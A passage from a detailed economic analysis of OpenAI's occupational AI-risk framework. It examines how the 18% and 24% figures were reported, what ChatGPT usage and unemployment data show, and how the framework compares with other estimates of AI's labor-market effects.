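Axios, which reported the story first, kept close to Richmond's wording. It wrote that 24% of roles "could see employment shrink", quoted the warning that the categories are not forecasts of job losses, and said that the 18% face the highest risk "relative to other groups".

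Other accounts were less careful. Kollmeyer, writing for MarketWatch, turned the risk of automation into a risk of being "eliminated" and reported that reorganization or expansion is more likely than outright job losses among the 18%. Richmond had said something similar about highly exposed jobs in general, but it makes no sense for the 18%, because the occupations that OpenAI expects to reorganize or grow are in the other groups. The article also raised the possibility of workplaces "dwindling down to just a few employees", but Richmond does not estimate future staffing levels.

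Retellings changed the meaning of the 24% even more. Richmond's summary says these jobs "may see declining employment". The policy chapter makes a weaker claim, that new tasks and higher productivity "could still reduce headcount in some roles". Describing the whole 24% as "headcount cuts" would present a possibility for some roles as a certainty for all of them. An online summary of EdTech Innovation Hub's *OpenAI finds 18 percent of US jobs at risk from AI* (2026) did much the same when it reported that "24% will shrink as tasks shift to AI".

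Some versions made the opposite mistake and left out the possible fall in employment. OpenAI's web page describes the group as "likely to reorganize rather than disappear" and says only that AI could reduce the labor needed "for some activities". OpenAI's newsletter was also too definite about the growing group, saying these jobs "will see more demand" when the April report said they "could grow".

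Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, gave the framework its most favorable review, in National Review. Strain called the paper "insightful" and praised it for considering demand and the need for human workers as well as exposure. The review discloses that Strain had been working with OpenAI, but its argument fits a view Strain had already set out elsewhere, that AI will disrupt some occupations, create others, and make workers better off overall. In one of Strain's examples, AI takes over a store manager's scheduling and inventory work, and the manager spends more time coaching staff and helping customers, which would reorganize the job without reducing employment.

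Strain's summary of the numbers contains small errors. Strain describes the 12% as a share of occupations and says OpenAI expects 46% of jobs "not to face near-term change", whereas Richmond expects less change. Strain calls the 18% "nearly 1 in 5", while Kollmeyer wrote "just 18%". Both descriptions are fair, but they leave very different impressions. Without "nearly", Strain's figure would be two percentage points too high, or about 3 million jobs.

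A more critical blog post, *The 80% That Stays Human Until It Doesn't*, argues that the framework "protects the job title, not what the job is made of". It predicts that once AI takes over a teacher's lesson planning or a doctor's documentation, employers will combine the remaining tasks into a new kind of job, and AI may then be able to do parts of that job too.

The post is right that the percentages count jobs under today's occupational titles. A teacher who keeps the title but loses half the work, or half the pay, still counts as one job in the same group. The criticism is weaker against a near-term estimate, because employers usually take years to redefine an occupation. Richmond also accepts that the boundaries between occupations can shift in the long run.

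### How OpenAI wants governments to use the groups

For the high-risk group, Richmond wants local monitoring, early-warning systems, and retraining, especially for work where people remain essential. OpenAI adds that jobs most need attention when they are concentrated in a few places or when their workers have few similar occupations to move into.

These proposals depend very little on the 18%. A state government that wanted to watch for job losses would need a list of occupations, where people work in them, and regular data on hiring. The national percentage provides none of this, and using it to estimate costs could be misleading. If employment in the group fell by 2%, about 530,000 jobs would disappear, and a retraining program with places for all 26.6 million workers would be 50 times too large.

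It is also unclear what an early-warning system should watch. In the European report, Richmond lists AI use, vacancies, wages, hours, training and movement between jobs as possible signals, and leaves future research to determine which best predicts change. Total employment is a poor choice because it falls only after companies have reorganized.

Workers in the high-risk group may not see a need for help. In OpenAI's survey, they were no more worried than most others about fewer hours, openings or jobs. Workers in the growing group were the most worried, with 51% concerned that AI might reduce the need for people in their roles. OpenAI suggests this is because they use AI more and a third of them work in technology, where layoffs have been in the news. They could also be right about their own occupations, since the grouping depends on GPT's estimates of demand, which could be wrong.

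In the reorganizing group, Richmond's staffing standards and professional guidance would shape workloads, service quality and workers' independence. On its web page, OpenAI adds updated training and clearer expectations about human oversight. It also asks whether entry-level jobs will still exist for people to learn the profession. This matters because a law firm that lets AI do all its junior work may later have trouble finding senior lawyers.

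Staffing standards could affect how many jobs remain. If a rule limits each social worker to 20 cases, a county with 2,000 cases needs 100 social workers, however much time AI saves. Without the rule, the county might give each worker 25 cases and employ 80. The standard would keep 20 jobs and might improve the service, but the county would give up most of the savings from AI. Richmond does not discuss this trade-off.

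OpenAI proposes different policies for the 18% and the 24%, so putting an occupation in the wrong group can matter even if it barely changes the percentages. HR specialists, who held 917,460 jobs in May 2024, are in the reorganizing group. If GPT-5.4 were wrong about whether their work needs a person, correcting the error would raise the 18% by only 0.6 percentage points. Until the error was corrected, OpenAI's proposals would offer these workers staffing rules instead of help finding other work.

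## What ChatGPT use and unemployment data show

Richmond compared the four groups using records of what people ask ChatGPT and government unemployment figures. The ChatGPT records are the source of one of the report's most repeated claims, that ChatGPT use is about three times as high in the jobs most at risk.

### How OpenAI measures use

Realized exposure is Richmond's estimate of how much of an occupation's working time goes to tasks that AI could speed up and that people already use ChatGPT for. Richmond matched anonymized, work-related conversations from the second half of 2025 to O*NET tasks, then compared each task's share of the conversations with its share of all hours Americans work. A task that takes up 2% of working hours counts as half realized if it makes up 1% of conversations, and fully realized if it makes up 2% or more.

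Take an invented economy with three tasks and 100 conversations:

| Task | Could AI speed it up? | Share of working hours | Conversations | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping accounts | Yes | 20% | 10 | Half realized |
| Writing letters | Yes | 10% | 80 | Fully realized |
| Driving a van | No | 70% | 10 | Not exposed |

A clerk who spends 30 hours a week on accounts and 10 on letters has a realized exposure of 62.5%, or (15 + 10) ÷ 40. If everyone used ChatGPT ten times as much for every task, each task's share of conversations would stay the same, and so would the clerk's score. If people wrote 180 letters with it instead of 80 and used it as much as before for everything else, accounts would fall from 10% to 5% of conversations, and the clerk's score would drop to about 44%.

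The score therefore measures the mix of use, not its volume. Richmond plans to index later editions to the 2025 level so they can show growth.

This also affects what Richmond calls the "capability overhang", the gap between what AI could do and what people use it for. Weighted by group size, realized exposure averages 13.5% of working time, against about 54% for theoretical exposure. Much of this gap could come from people using ChatGPT heavily for a few things, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of AI's potential is unused. In the invented economy, only 20 of the 100 conversations count toward realized exposure, because most of the letters are above the cap. By the same arithmetic, if Richmond matched every conversation to a task, about 86% of real work-related use was either above the cap or on tasks that the 2023 labels treat as unexposed.

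The data cover only consumer accounts. At OpenAI's April panel, Richmond said that about 30% of consumer use is work-related. The figures leave out companies that give their staff business accounts or build automated help desks on OpenAI's models. This is a serious omission for customer service, where the automation most likely to replace a worker is software the employer installs.

### Three times as much as what?

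These are the averages for each group. The last column is realized exposure divided by theoretical exposure:

| Group | Theoretical exposure | Realized exposure | Part of exposed time realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% |
| Growing | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% |
| Reorganizing | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% |
| Less-change | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% |

Richmond's summary puts use at "about 3x more" in jobs "more susceptible to automation" than in jobs facing less immediate pressure. Whether that is right depends on which groups are being compared:

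| Comparison of realized exposure | Ratio |
|---|---|
| High-risk group to less-change group | 3.7 |
| All three exposed groups together to less-change group | 3.1 |
| High-risk group to all jobs | 1.8 |
| High-risk group to reorganizing group | 1.6 |
| High-risk group to growing group | 1.05 |

The figure of three fits best if "more susceptible" means all three exposed groups, or the high-risk and reorganizing groups together, for which the ratio is 2.9. But elsewhere in the report, Richmond applies the figure to the jobs "most at risk of automation". OpenAI went further on its web page, saying that use in the most at-risk occupations is roughly three times as prevalent as "across the workforce more broadly". Based on the published averages, that ratio is 1.8. Kollmeyer repeated the claim, saying there was three times more use in the jobs most at risk.

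Most of the difference between the high-risk and less-change groups comes from how the measure is defined. Only exposed tasks can count as realized, so the less-change group could not score above 27.4%. Theoretical exposure is 3.3 times as high in the high-risk group, so that group's score would also be 3.3 times as high if people used ChatGPT for the same share of exposed time in every group.

These figures do not clearly support Richmond's conclusion that exposure alone is a weak predictor of pressure on jobs, and that this validates the framework's "core thesis". The four groups rank in the same order on realized exposure as on theoretical exposure, and realized exposure is between 22% and 31% of theoretical exposure in every group, so exposure alone predicts use quite well.

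The figures also provide little evidence about the tests of demand and human necessity. Use is almost the same in the high-risk group, where OpenAI expects the most pressure, as in the growing group, where it expects demand to support employment. This doesn't count against the framework, because a tool can be equally popular in expanding and shrinking occupations, but it does mean that usage can't confirm which occupations are expanding and which are shrinking. The reorganizing group uses AI for 22% of its exposed time, compared with 26% for the high-risk group. One might expect this if people are harder to replace in the reorganizing group, but the difference is small and Richmond gives no margin of error.

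### Whose use is it?

Richmond did not know the occupation of any ChatGPT user. If a restaurant owner asks ChatGPT for help with the accounts, the conversation can raise the score for bookkeepers, even if no bookkeeper has ever used ChatGPT.

Later research by OpenAI suggests that workers often use ChatGPT for tasks from other occupations. In *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), Chin and Richmond identified users' occupations from the roles they gave when signing up for ChatGPT Business, and found that more than two-fifths of occupation-specific messages were about another occupation's tasks. The share was 77% for customer experience workers, 69% for human resources workers and 56% for legal workers. Financial calculation was among the three most common tasks from another occupation in all seven of the other occupation groups studied.

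An occupation may be threatened more by outsiders using AI to do its tasks than by its own members using AI. A bookkeeper who works faster with ChatGPT may keep the client, while a restaurant owner who does the books with ChatGPT may no longer need a bookkeeper. Richmond measured ChatGPT use by anyone for the kinds of tasks found in high-risk jobs, so "ChatGPT is used more in high-risk jobs" is a misleading description of the finding.

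The same research found that 61.5% of messages were about activities such as writing, summarizing and scheduling, which OpenAI considered too common to belong to any one occupation. The April report does not explain how Richmond matched messages like these to O*NET tasks. Clerical occupations have many such tasks, so the matching method could matter a good deal for the high-risk group.

### Did usage help form the groups?

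The April report's main text treats ChatGPT usage as a check on the finished occupation groups, but its appendix indicates that usage helped sort occupations into those groups. If the appendix is right, the comparison above is partly circular. In June, Richmond wrote that the European version, "unlike the U.S. analysis", does not validate its classifications against data on actual use, which supports the main text's account.

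Even if usage affected the sorting, the problem would be limited. Scaling an occupation's net employment effect by realized exposure would change the effect's size but could not turn a loss into a gain, and the need for a human worker does not depend on usage. The data could therefore have influenced only which occupations passed the exposure test. That would inflate the ratio of 3.7 between the high-risk and less-change groups, but it would not explain why the high-risk and growing groups are so close.

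### Unemployment since early 2024

Richmond also looked for differences between the groups in the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly survey of households:

| Group | Early 2024 | Early 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 3.3% | 3.6% | +0.3 |
| Reorganizing | 2.9% | 3.2% | +0.3 |
| Growing | 3.5% | 3.8% | +0.3 |
| Less-change | 4.5% | 5.1% | +0.6 |

Unemployment rose most in the less-change group, the jobs where AI can do the least. The difference is smaller in relative terms because this group started from a higher rate. Its unemployment rate rose by about 13%, compared with 9% or 10% in the other groups. The three exposed groups rose by the same number of percentage points, so there is no sign yet of the different outcomes the framework predicts for them.

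OpenAI rightly does not take this as proof that AI has had no effect. Many other things affect unemployment, and the less-change group includes construction and food service, where jobs depend heavily on the economy. The comparison also begins more than a year after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so it leaves out any earlier change.

The rate also leaves out people looking for their first job, because Richmond grouped employed people by their current occupation and unemployed people by their most recent one.

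Suppose 35 of 1,000 bookkeepers are unemployed, a rate of 3.5%. Employers then stop taking on trainees, and 30 graduates who would have become bookkeepers can't find work. The unemployment rate for bookkeepers stays at 3.5%, but it would be 6.3% if it included the graduates. If the graduates waited tables as students, they count as unemployed waiters and probably raise the rate in the less-change group instead. The rate for bookkeepers also excludes experienced bookkeepers who give up looking for work, and those who become bus drivers count as employed drivers.

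### What payroll records show about young workers

Payroll records can show a fall in hiring that the unemployment rate misses. Three Stanford economists have used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to follow employment by age and occupation. They ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into five levels, using the same 2023 labels that Richmond uses but giving half weight to tasks that need additional software.

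The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. The estimate used data up to September 2025 and accounted for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a general hiring freeze. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable or growing.

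The August 2026 update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 1,000 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 890 at the end, 19% fewer than the 1,100 there would have been if they had kept pace with their peers.

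The shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, based on a plain comparison with no adjustment for firms. The economists' earlier figure of 16% came from a different measure, so it isn't directly comparable with the 19%.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by about 6% overall. Firms were not dismissing more young people in exposed jobs either. The rate at which young workers left these jobs fell by at least as much as in the least exposed occupations, while the gap in hiring widened. This kind of change could easily fail to show up in Richmond's unemployment figures.

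Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Rising interest rates explain almost none of the difference, and neither does the post-pandemic slump in technology hiring, since the pattern remains when technology firms are excluded. Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Before any adjustment, young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation halves the fall to 9 points. In a second sample of firms, the same adjustment cuts it from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance. However, the adjustment may go too far, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and courses, so education could be part of how AI affects hiring.

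The pandemic also complicates the timing. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 came after late 2022, by which time a return to normal should have ended.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply outside ADP's customers, because the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap was 2.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points) and differ most in education, health and public administration.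 Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey explain some of the disagreement. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes the update, adds that the estimates allowing for firm-wide changes, which had produced the 16%, have become more sensitive to the details of the method.

Other US research is similarly mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, which found a consistent pattern by age and industry in government records, with fewer young people entering AI-exposed work. They also cite an analysis of California unemployment insurance claims by Hyman and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. That points to layoffs as well as weaker hiring. But Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs had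 begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT, and Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weaker hiring of young people.

Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues sorted occupations by exposure alone, so their results don't test the framework directly. But the results do raise a problem for it. They found that young workers lost ground in occupations such as software developer and customer service representative. By Richmond's estimates, developers seem to belong in the growing group and customer service representatives in the high-risk group. The placement of developers may be right, because their total employment could still grow if firms hire more experienced ones. But a 23-year-old looking for a first programming job could be in a much worse position than "jobs that grow with AI" implies.

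### What workers expect

Workers' worries do not follow the framework's ranking either. In OpenAI's survey of 5,060 people, the growing group was the most worried (51%) and the less-change group the least, while the high-risk group was no more worried than most others. People in high-risk jobs were also about as likely as people in less risky jobs to think their work would still need a person in two to five years.

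OpenAI nevertheless writes that people in high-risk jobs "are aware of how their roles are at risk". Its evidence is that they were much more likely to want a say in how their workplace uses AI. But that conclusion doesn't fit well with their answers, which showed no extra worry. People may also want control over a new tool for other reasons, such as hoping to benefit from it.

The growing group's worry is easier to explain, because about 72% of its members use AI every week and 42% several times a day, which OpenAI describes as the most of any group. Those who work in technology may also have noticed weaker hiring of junior workers. The group was also keener than the general public on workers sharing the gains when AI makes a workplace more productive (25% against 16%).

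These answers are also relevant to the ChatGPT figures. When OpenAI asked people about their own use, the growing group reported more than the high-risk group. When Richmond matched conversations to tasks, the high-risk group had slightly more use. The two measures differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that many of the conversations about tasks in high-risk jobs come from people in other jobs.

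### Better data on the way

At the April panel, Richmond complained that the United States has no good administrative records of employment by occupation linked to tax or wage data, so economists have to rely on smaller surveys. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis with one such survey, the CPS, it included too few young people in each occupation to give a clear answer.

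The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the main payroll results every month on a public dashboard. OpenAI's data from business accounts show what people in a given role use ChatGPT for, which the consumer data could not. If OpenAI published those data by group, outsiders could check whether high-risk workers really use ChatGPT more.

On 30 April 2026, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced a broader scheme, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, which went to the Senate's labor committee. The bill would let AI companies and their large customers give the Department of Labor aggregate data on the kinds of tasks people use AI for, broken down by place, age and time. The department would put the combined data in a public database and report to Congress every year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Brynjolfsson support the bill, according to *Warner,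 Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Warner's office.

Companies' participation under the bill is voluntary, and federal agencies could not penalize them for refusing. The published data could not identify which company supplied them, so nobody could use the database to check OpenAI's figures. The suggested categories, such as writing, coding and research, are also too broad to sort 921 occupations. Warner's earlier AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act is stricter because it would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs.

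A less prominent clause in the bill, which may be more useful, directs the Department of Labor to set up a working group on publishing employment data by both age and occupation, so that researchers can see how AI affects people at the start of their careers. The data could show whether the gap in ADP's records exists nationwide, and whether it is wider in the high-risk group than in the growing group. The bill sets no deadline for the working group to finish.

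## How the figures compare with other estimates

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (Chopard, Cotet and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the French Treasury, charts 13 published estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI, including OpenAI's. The estimates range from 5% to 60%, but they cover different countries and count different things. Depending on the estimate, a job counts if AI could do many of its tasks, if machines already do many of them and nothing else protects the worker, or if the worker will probably have to find another occupation.

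OpenAI's 18% and 24% go further than a count of jobs exposed to AI, because Richmond also accounts for demand and the need for a person to do the work, but they are not estimates of how many jobs will be lost.

### Counts of exposed jobs

Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 19% of US workers were in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed to LLMs. OpenAI researchers worked on both that figure and the 18%, but the similarity is a coincidence and neither confirms the other. The 19% covers everyone in an occupation above the cutoff, without accounting for demand or the need for a person, and gives half weight to tasks that need additional software. Richmond gives those tasks full weight, so 54% of jobs pass the exposure test, and then applies tests for demand and the need for a person, which reduce the share to 18%.

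The two figures also describe different workers. Eloundou and colleagues compared five levels of preparation, from jobs that take a few months to learn to those that take four years or more. No workers at the lowest level were in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed, compared with 34.5% and 26.5% at the top two levels. Workers in jobs that require a long education are therefore more likely to be among the 19%, while OpenAI's examples of high-risk jobs include data entry and bookkeeping.

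The upper figure in the 2023 paper is the better match for OpenAI's 54%. Based on human ratings, up to 49% of workers were in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed when additional software was counted in full, compared with 3% when it was left out. In the version published in *Science* in 2024, Eloundou and colleagues gave these shares as just over 46% and 1.8%.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used the 2024 paper's task categories to group jobs by how much of their work AI could replace. AI could replace none of the work in 29% of jobs, less than half in another 29%, and all of it in about 1%. That leaves about 41% of jobs, where AI could replace at least half of the work but not all of it. Figures of 1%, 19% and 46% from this line of research could all be quoted as the share of American jobs exposed to AI.

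The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, estimates how far AI could automate a task, not how much time it could save. For *Generative AI and jobs* (2025), the ILO asked 1,640 workers about a sample of 2,861 tasks from Poland's occupational classification. It compared their answers with the views of international experts, who discussed the tasks over several rounds, and sorted exposed occupations into four levels. About 25% of the world's workers are in one of the four levels, but only 3.3% are in the highest, according to an EU summary of the study (Párraga Pérez, 2025).

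The ILO's top level is far smaller than OpenAI's high-risk group, even though the ILO doesn't account for demand. One reason is that the ILO's estimate covers the whole world, including countries where few people work in offices. In high-income countries, 34% of jobs are in one of the ILO's four levels, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade.

*Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, uses data on what people already do with AI to calculate an "observed exposure" for each occupation. A task counts only if it was rated feasible in the 2023 labels and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Use that automates the task gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half.

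Suppose a clerk works 40 hours a week. People use Claude to automate tasks that take up 16 hours, to help with tasks that take up 12, and hardly at all for the rest. Observed exposure counts the automated hours in full and the assisted hours at half, so the clerk's is (16 + 6) ÷ 40, or 55%. OpenAI's realized exposure is similar, but Richmond does not separate automating a task from helping with it.

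Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data-entry keyers, whom OpenAI puts in the high-risk group, are at 67%. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero because people rarely use Claude for their tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory do not set a level at which a job counts as at risk, so they have no single percentage to compare with OpenAI's 18%.

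A comparison with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job growth projections for 2024 to 2034 gives some support to Richmond's complaint about exposure rankings. For every 10-point increase in observed exposure, an occupation's projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower on average. Theoretical exposure alone has no such relationship with projected growth. The effect is small, since projected growth is only about 4 points lower at a score of 67% than at zero. The projections are also forecasts, so the comparison doesn't show that jobs have actually disappeared.

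The International Monetary Fund's *Gen-AI* (2024) measures jobs' exposure to AI and partly considers whether they still need a person. It counts an occupation as exposed if it scores above the median on an index linking AI's abilities to the human abilities the occupation requires. *Gen-AI* estimates that almost 40% of the world's jobs are in exposed occupations. In advanced economies the share is 60%, made up of 27% with high "complementarity" and 33% with low. Complementarity is high where conditions such as responsibility for other people make AI more likely to assist a worker than to replace one.

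A cutoff at the median classifies about half of all occupations as exposed, however capable AI is, so the 60% mostly reflects how many people work in those occupations. The division into 27% and 33% is more informative. It resembles OpenAI's test of human necessity, but the IMF doesn't consider demand, so the 33% can include an occupation that OpenAI expects to grow. A later IMF note, *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte 2026), links the spread of AI skills to lower employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity. This is a correlation, but it suggests the distinction is worth making.

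### Estimates that allow for barriers or demand

The estimate most like OpenAI's comes from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which published it about two weeks earlier. *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces* (Emerson, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) found that 43% of US jobs are in roles where tasks that AI could automate take up more than 40% of the time. These tasks follow established rules, use data AI can obtain, and need little physical presence, emotional skill or open-ended reasoning.

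Emerson and colleagues then divided the 43% by whether AI would replace or assist the worker and whether cheaper output would find new buyers. They call a role "substituted" (12% of US jobs) if AI replaces the worker and demand is limited, as with call center representatives. "Rebalanced" roles (14%), such as content marketing, also have limited demand, but AI mainly assists the worker. Where demand can expand, roles are "amplified" (5%) if AI assists the worker, as with software engineers, and "divergent" (12%) if AI replaces the worker, as with insurance sales agents.

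BCG's substituted roles correspond to OpenAI's high-risk group, and its rebalanced roles to the reorganizing group. BCG puts 26% of jobs in these two groups, compared with OpenAI's 42%. BCG's total is lower partly because fewer jobs pass its exposure test (43%, compared with 54% for OpenAI). BCG is also more optimistic about demand, which it expects to expand in 40% of the jobs that pass (17 of 43 percentage points), compared with 22% (12 of 54) for OpenAI.

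Emerson and colleagues also had better data on demand in one respect. They compared past changes in each industry's prices with changes in its output, and used job openings as a sign of unmet demand, whereas Richmond asked a language model. But industry figures don't show how demand differs between occupations within an industry. For example, lower insurance prices may bring in more customers without creating more work for the insurer's bookkeepers.

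In OpenAI's framework, a license is also a reason an occupation may still need people, while Emerson and colleagues count it as an obstacle to growth because employers cannot quickly hire more licensed workers when demand rises. A license can have both effects in the same occupation. BCG puts many lawyers in the amplified group, expecting lower costs to bring in more work in areas such as compliance, while OpenAI puts lawyers in the reorganizing group.

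Unlike OpenAI, BCG estimates how many jobs could be lost. It multiplies the number of jobs in substituted roles by the share of the work AI could automate. For divergent roles, it also multiplies the result by a factor between 0.5 and 1 to allow for growing demand. Assuming, for illustration, that the automatable share averaged 60% in both groups, losses would equal 7.2% of all US jobs in substituted roles and between 3.6% and 7.2% in divergent roles. The total would be 10.8% to 14.4%, close to BCG's published range of 10% to 15% over four to five years or longer.

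Applying the same multiplication to OpenAI's 18% would be a mistake. Exposed tasks take up 90% of working time in the high-risk group, but AI may only halve the time those tasks take. BCG's formula also makes the strong assumption that, in substituted roles, employers turn every automated hour into job cuts. Emerson and colleagues say their analysis is not a forecast of unemployment.

SHRM, the professional association for human resources managers, estimates that 5.1% of US jobs, or about 7.9 million, face high displacement risk (SHRM 2026). It surveyed 14,245 US workers in April about their own jobs, and counted a job as high risk if automation already does at least half the tasks and the worker reports no nontechnical barrier to replacement. These criteria are similar to OpenAI's exposure and human necessity tests, but SHRM leaves out demand.

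Automation already does at least half the tasks in 20% of jobs, and 39.6% of jobs have no barrier. If barriers were equally common at every level of automation, about 7.9% of jobs would meet both conditions. The actual figure is lower because barriers are more common in highly automated jobs, where about three-quarters of workers report one. In computer and mathematical occupations, for example, 51.2% of jobs are at least half automated, but 78.2% have a barrier.

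SHRM also counts barriers to automation that Richmond excludes, which helps explain why OpenAI's 18% is so much larger than SHRM's 5.1%. Workers could name legal requirements, clients' preference for a person, company policy, or a person being cheaper. Clients' preference was the most common, reported for 62.7% of the jobs with a barrier.

Another reason for the gap is that SHRM measures what automation does now, while OpenAI estimates what AI could do. SHRM's figures can therefore change quickly. The share of computer and mathematical jobs that were at least half automated rose from 32% in 2025 to 51.2% in 2026, though SHRM thinks some of the rise is because workers have become more aware of automation. Over the same year, the share of all jobs at high risk fell from 6% to 5.1%, because more workers in automated jobs reported barriers. Workers may know their jobs better than any outside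 rater, but they also have a motive to believe that nobody could replace them.

SHRM's own definitions have varied too. HR Brew's *SHRM research finds nearly 20 million jobs are at risk for displacement* (May 2025) reported an SHRM estimate that 12.6% of jobs were at high or very high risk. That is about twice the 6% SHRM now gives for 2025, so comparing 12.6% with this year's 5.1% would greatly exaggerate the fall since 2025.

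Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), researchers at Brookings and the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated how well workers exposed to AI could adapt if they lost their jobs. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* scores occupations on workers' savings, age, transferable skills and the density of local job markets. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in the least adaptable quarter.

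The 37.1 million workers are defined as the most exposed quarter of the workforce, so their number doesn't measure how much AI can do. The estimate is more useful for showing how differently those workers could cope. Software developers and lawyers are highly exposed but well placed to find other work. The 6.1 million, by contrast, are mostly in clerical jobs, including 2.5 million office clerks and 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, and about 86% are women.

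This measure has no counterpart among OpenAI's three tests. It is closer to Richmond's policy advice for the high-risk group, which includes helping workers move into jobs where people remain essential. OpenAI could use it to decide which of the 26.6 million jobs in that group need attention first. But the number depends on how the analysis is done. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, another version of the research, covers 300 occupations instead of 356 and finds that only 3.3 million workers are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt.

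### Workers who may have to move

The McKinsey Global Institute's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, September 2026) estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need to move to new ones over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how quickly employers adopt automation and how this affects their need for labor. The central estimate of 11 million is about 7% of current employees.

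Ramírez and colleagues estimate that automation could reduce the demand for labor by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs, while growth elsewhere in the economy could add more than 40 million. Most of these changes would take place within occupations, but 11 million workers would have to move to a different occupation.

In a hypothetical economy with 1,000 clerks and 1,000 nurses, automation does the work of 300 clerks and 100 nurses, reducing the demand for labor by 400 jobs. Economic growth creates work for another 100 clerks and 350 nurses. The economy now has 50 more jobs than before, but it needs only 800 clerks. About 200 clerks have to find other work, which is half the 400 jobs' worth of labor that automation saved.

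If OpenAI put clerks in its high-risk group and nurses in its less-change group, all 1,000 clerks would count toward the high-risk share. That share would be 50% of jobs, although a tenth of workers would need to move.

McKinsey's figure of 11 million workers is also compatible with OpenAI's percentages. OpenAI's high-risk and reorganizing groups together contain about 62 million jobs. Even if all 11 million workers came from those groups, they would be only about 18% of the people in them, or between 10% and 26% across McKinsey's range. This 18% is unrelated to OpenAI's estimate that 18% of jobs are at higher automation risk.

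The real overlap is probably smaller. McKinsey also includes automation other than AI and wider changes in the economy, and its declining occupations include transportation and logistics, where much of the work is physical. It looks to 2035, while OpenAI describes short-term pressure. OpenAI does not claim that AI will eliminate 42% of jobs, which would be hard to reconcile with McKinsey's estimate.

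Where workers can go may matter more to them than how many have to move. Only roughly 1.6 million of the 11 million who have to move, or about one in seven, could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70% of declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, while about 60% of growing employment is in the highest-paid two-fifths. About 85% of growing jobs require a credential. A clerk who loses a job may therefore qualify for few vacancies, even if there are plenty.

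Other estimates concern jobs already lost. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) put the net effect of AI at about 16,000 fewer new US jobs a month over the previous year, with unemployment 0.1 percentage points higher. Over twelve months that is 192,000 jobs, or roughly 0.1% of all US jobs. Goldman Sachs' economists subtract the jobs gained where AI assists workers from those lost where it replaces them, so the gross loss is larger. Like OpenAI, they expect cheaper output to raise demand in some occupations. Their estimate covers only AI's effect so far, so it does not rule out a much larger effect later.

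### How 47% became 9%

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerization, perhaps within a decade or two. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9% because they measured jobs differently.

Frey and Osborne judged whether machines could automate a sample of occupations, then used a machine-learning classifier to estimate the rest. Everyone in an occupation got the same score. Arntz and colleagues used a survey of what individual workers did and found that many people in supposedly automatable occupations had tasks that were hard to automate.

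Suppose a job counts as high risk if it scores above 70%, and 100 bookkeepers all score 80% based on their occupation's official description. All 100 count as high risk. A survey then finds that 15 of them do almost nothing but routine entries, while the other 85 also advise clients and sort out disputes. If the first 15 score 85% and the others score 60%, only 15 count as high risk, even though neither the work nor the software has changed.

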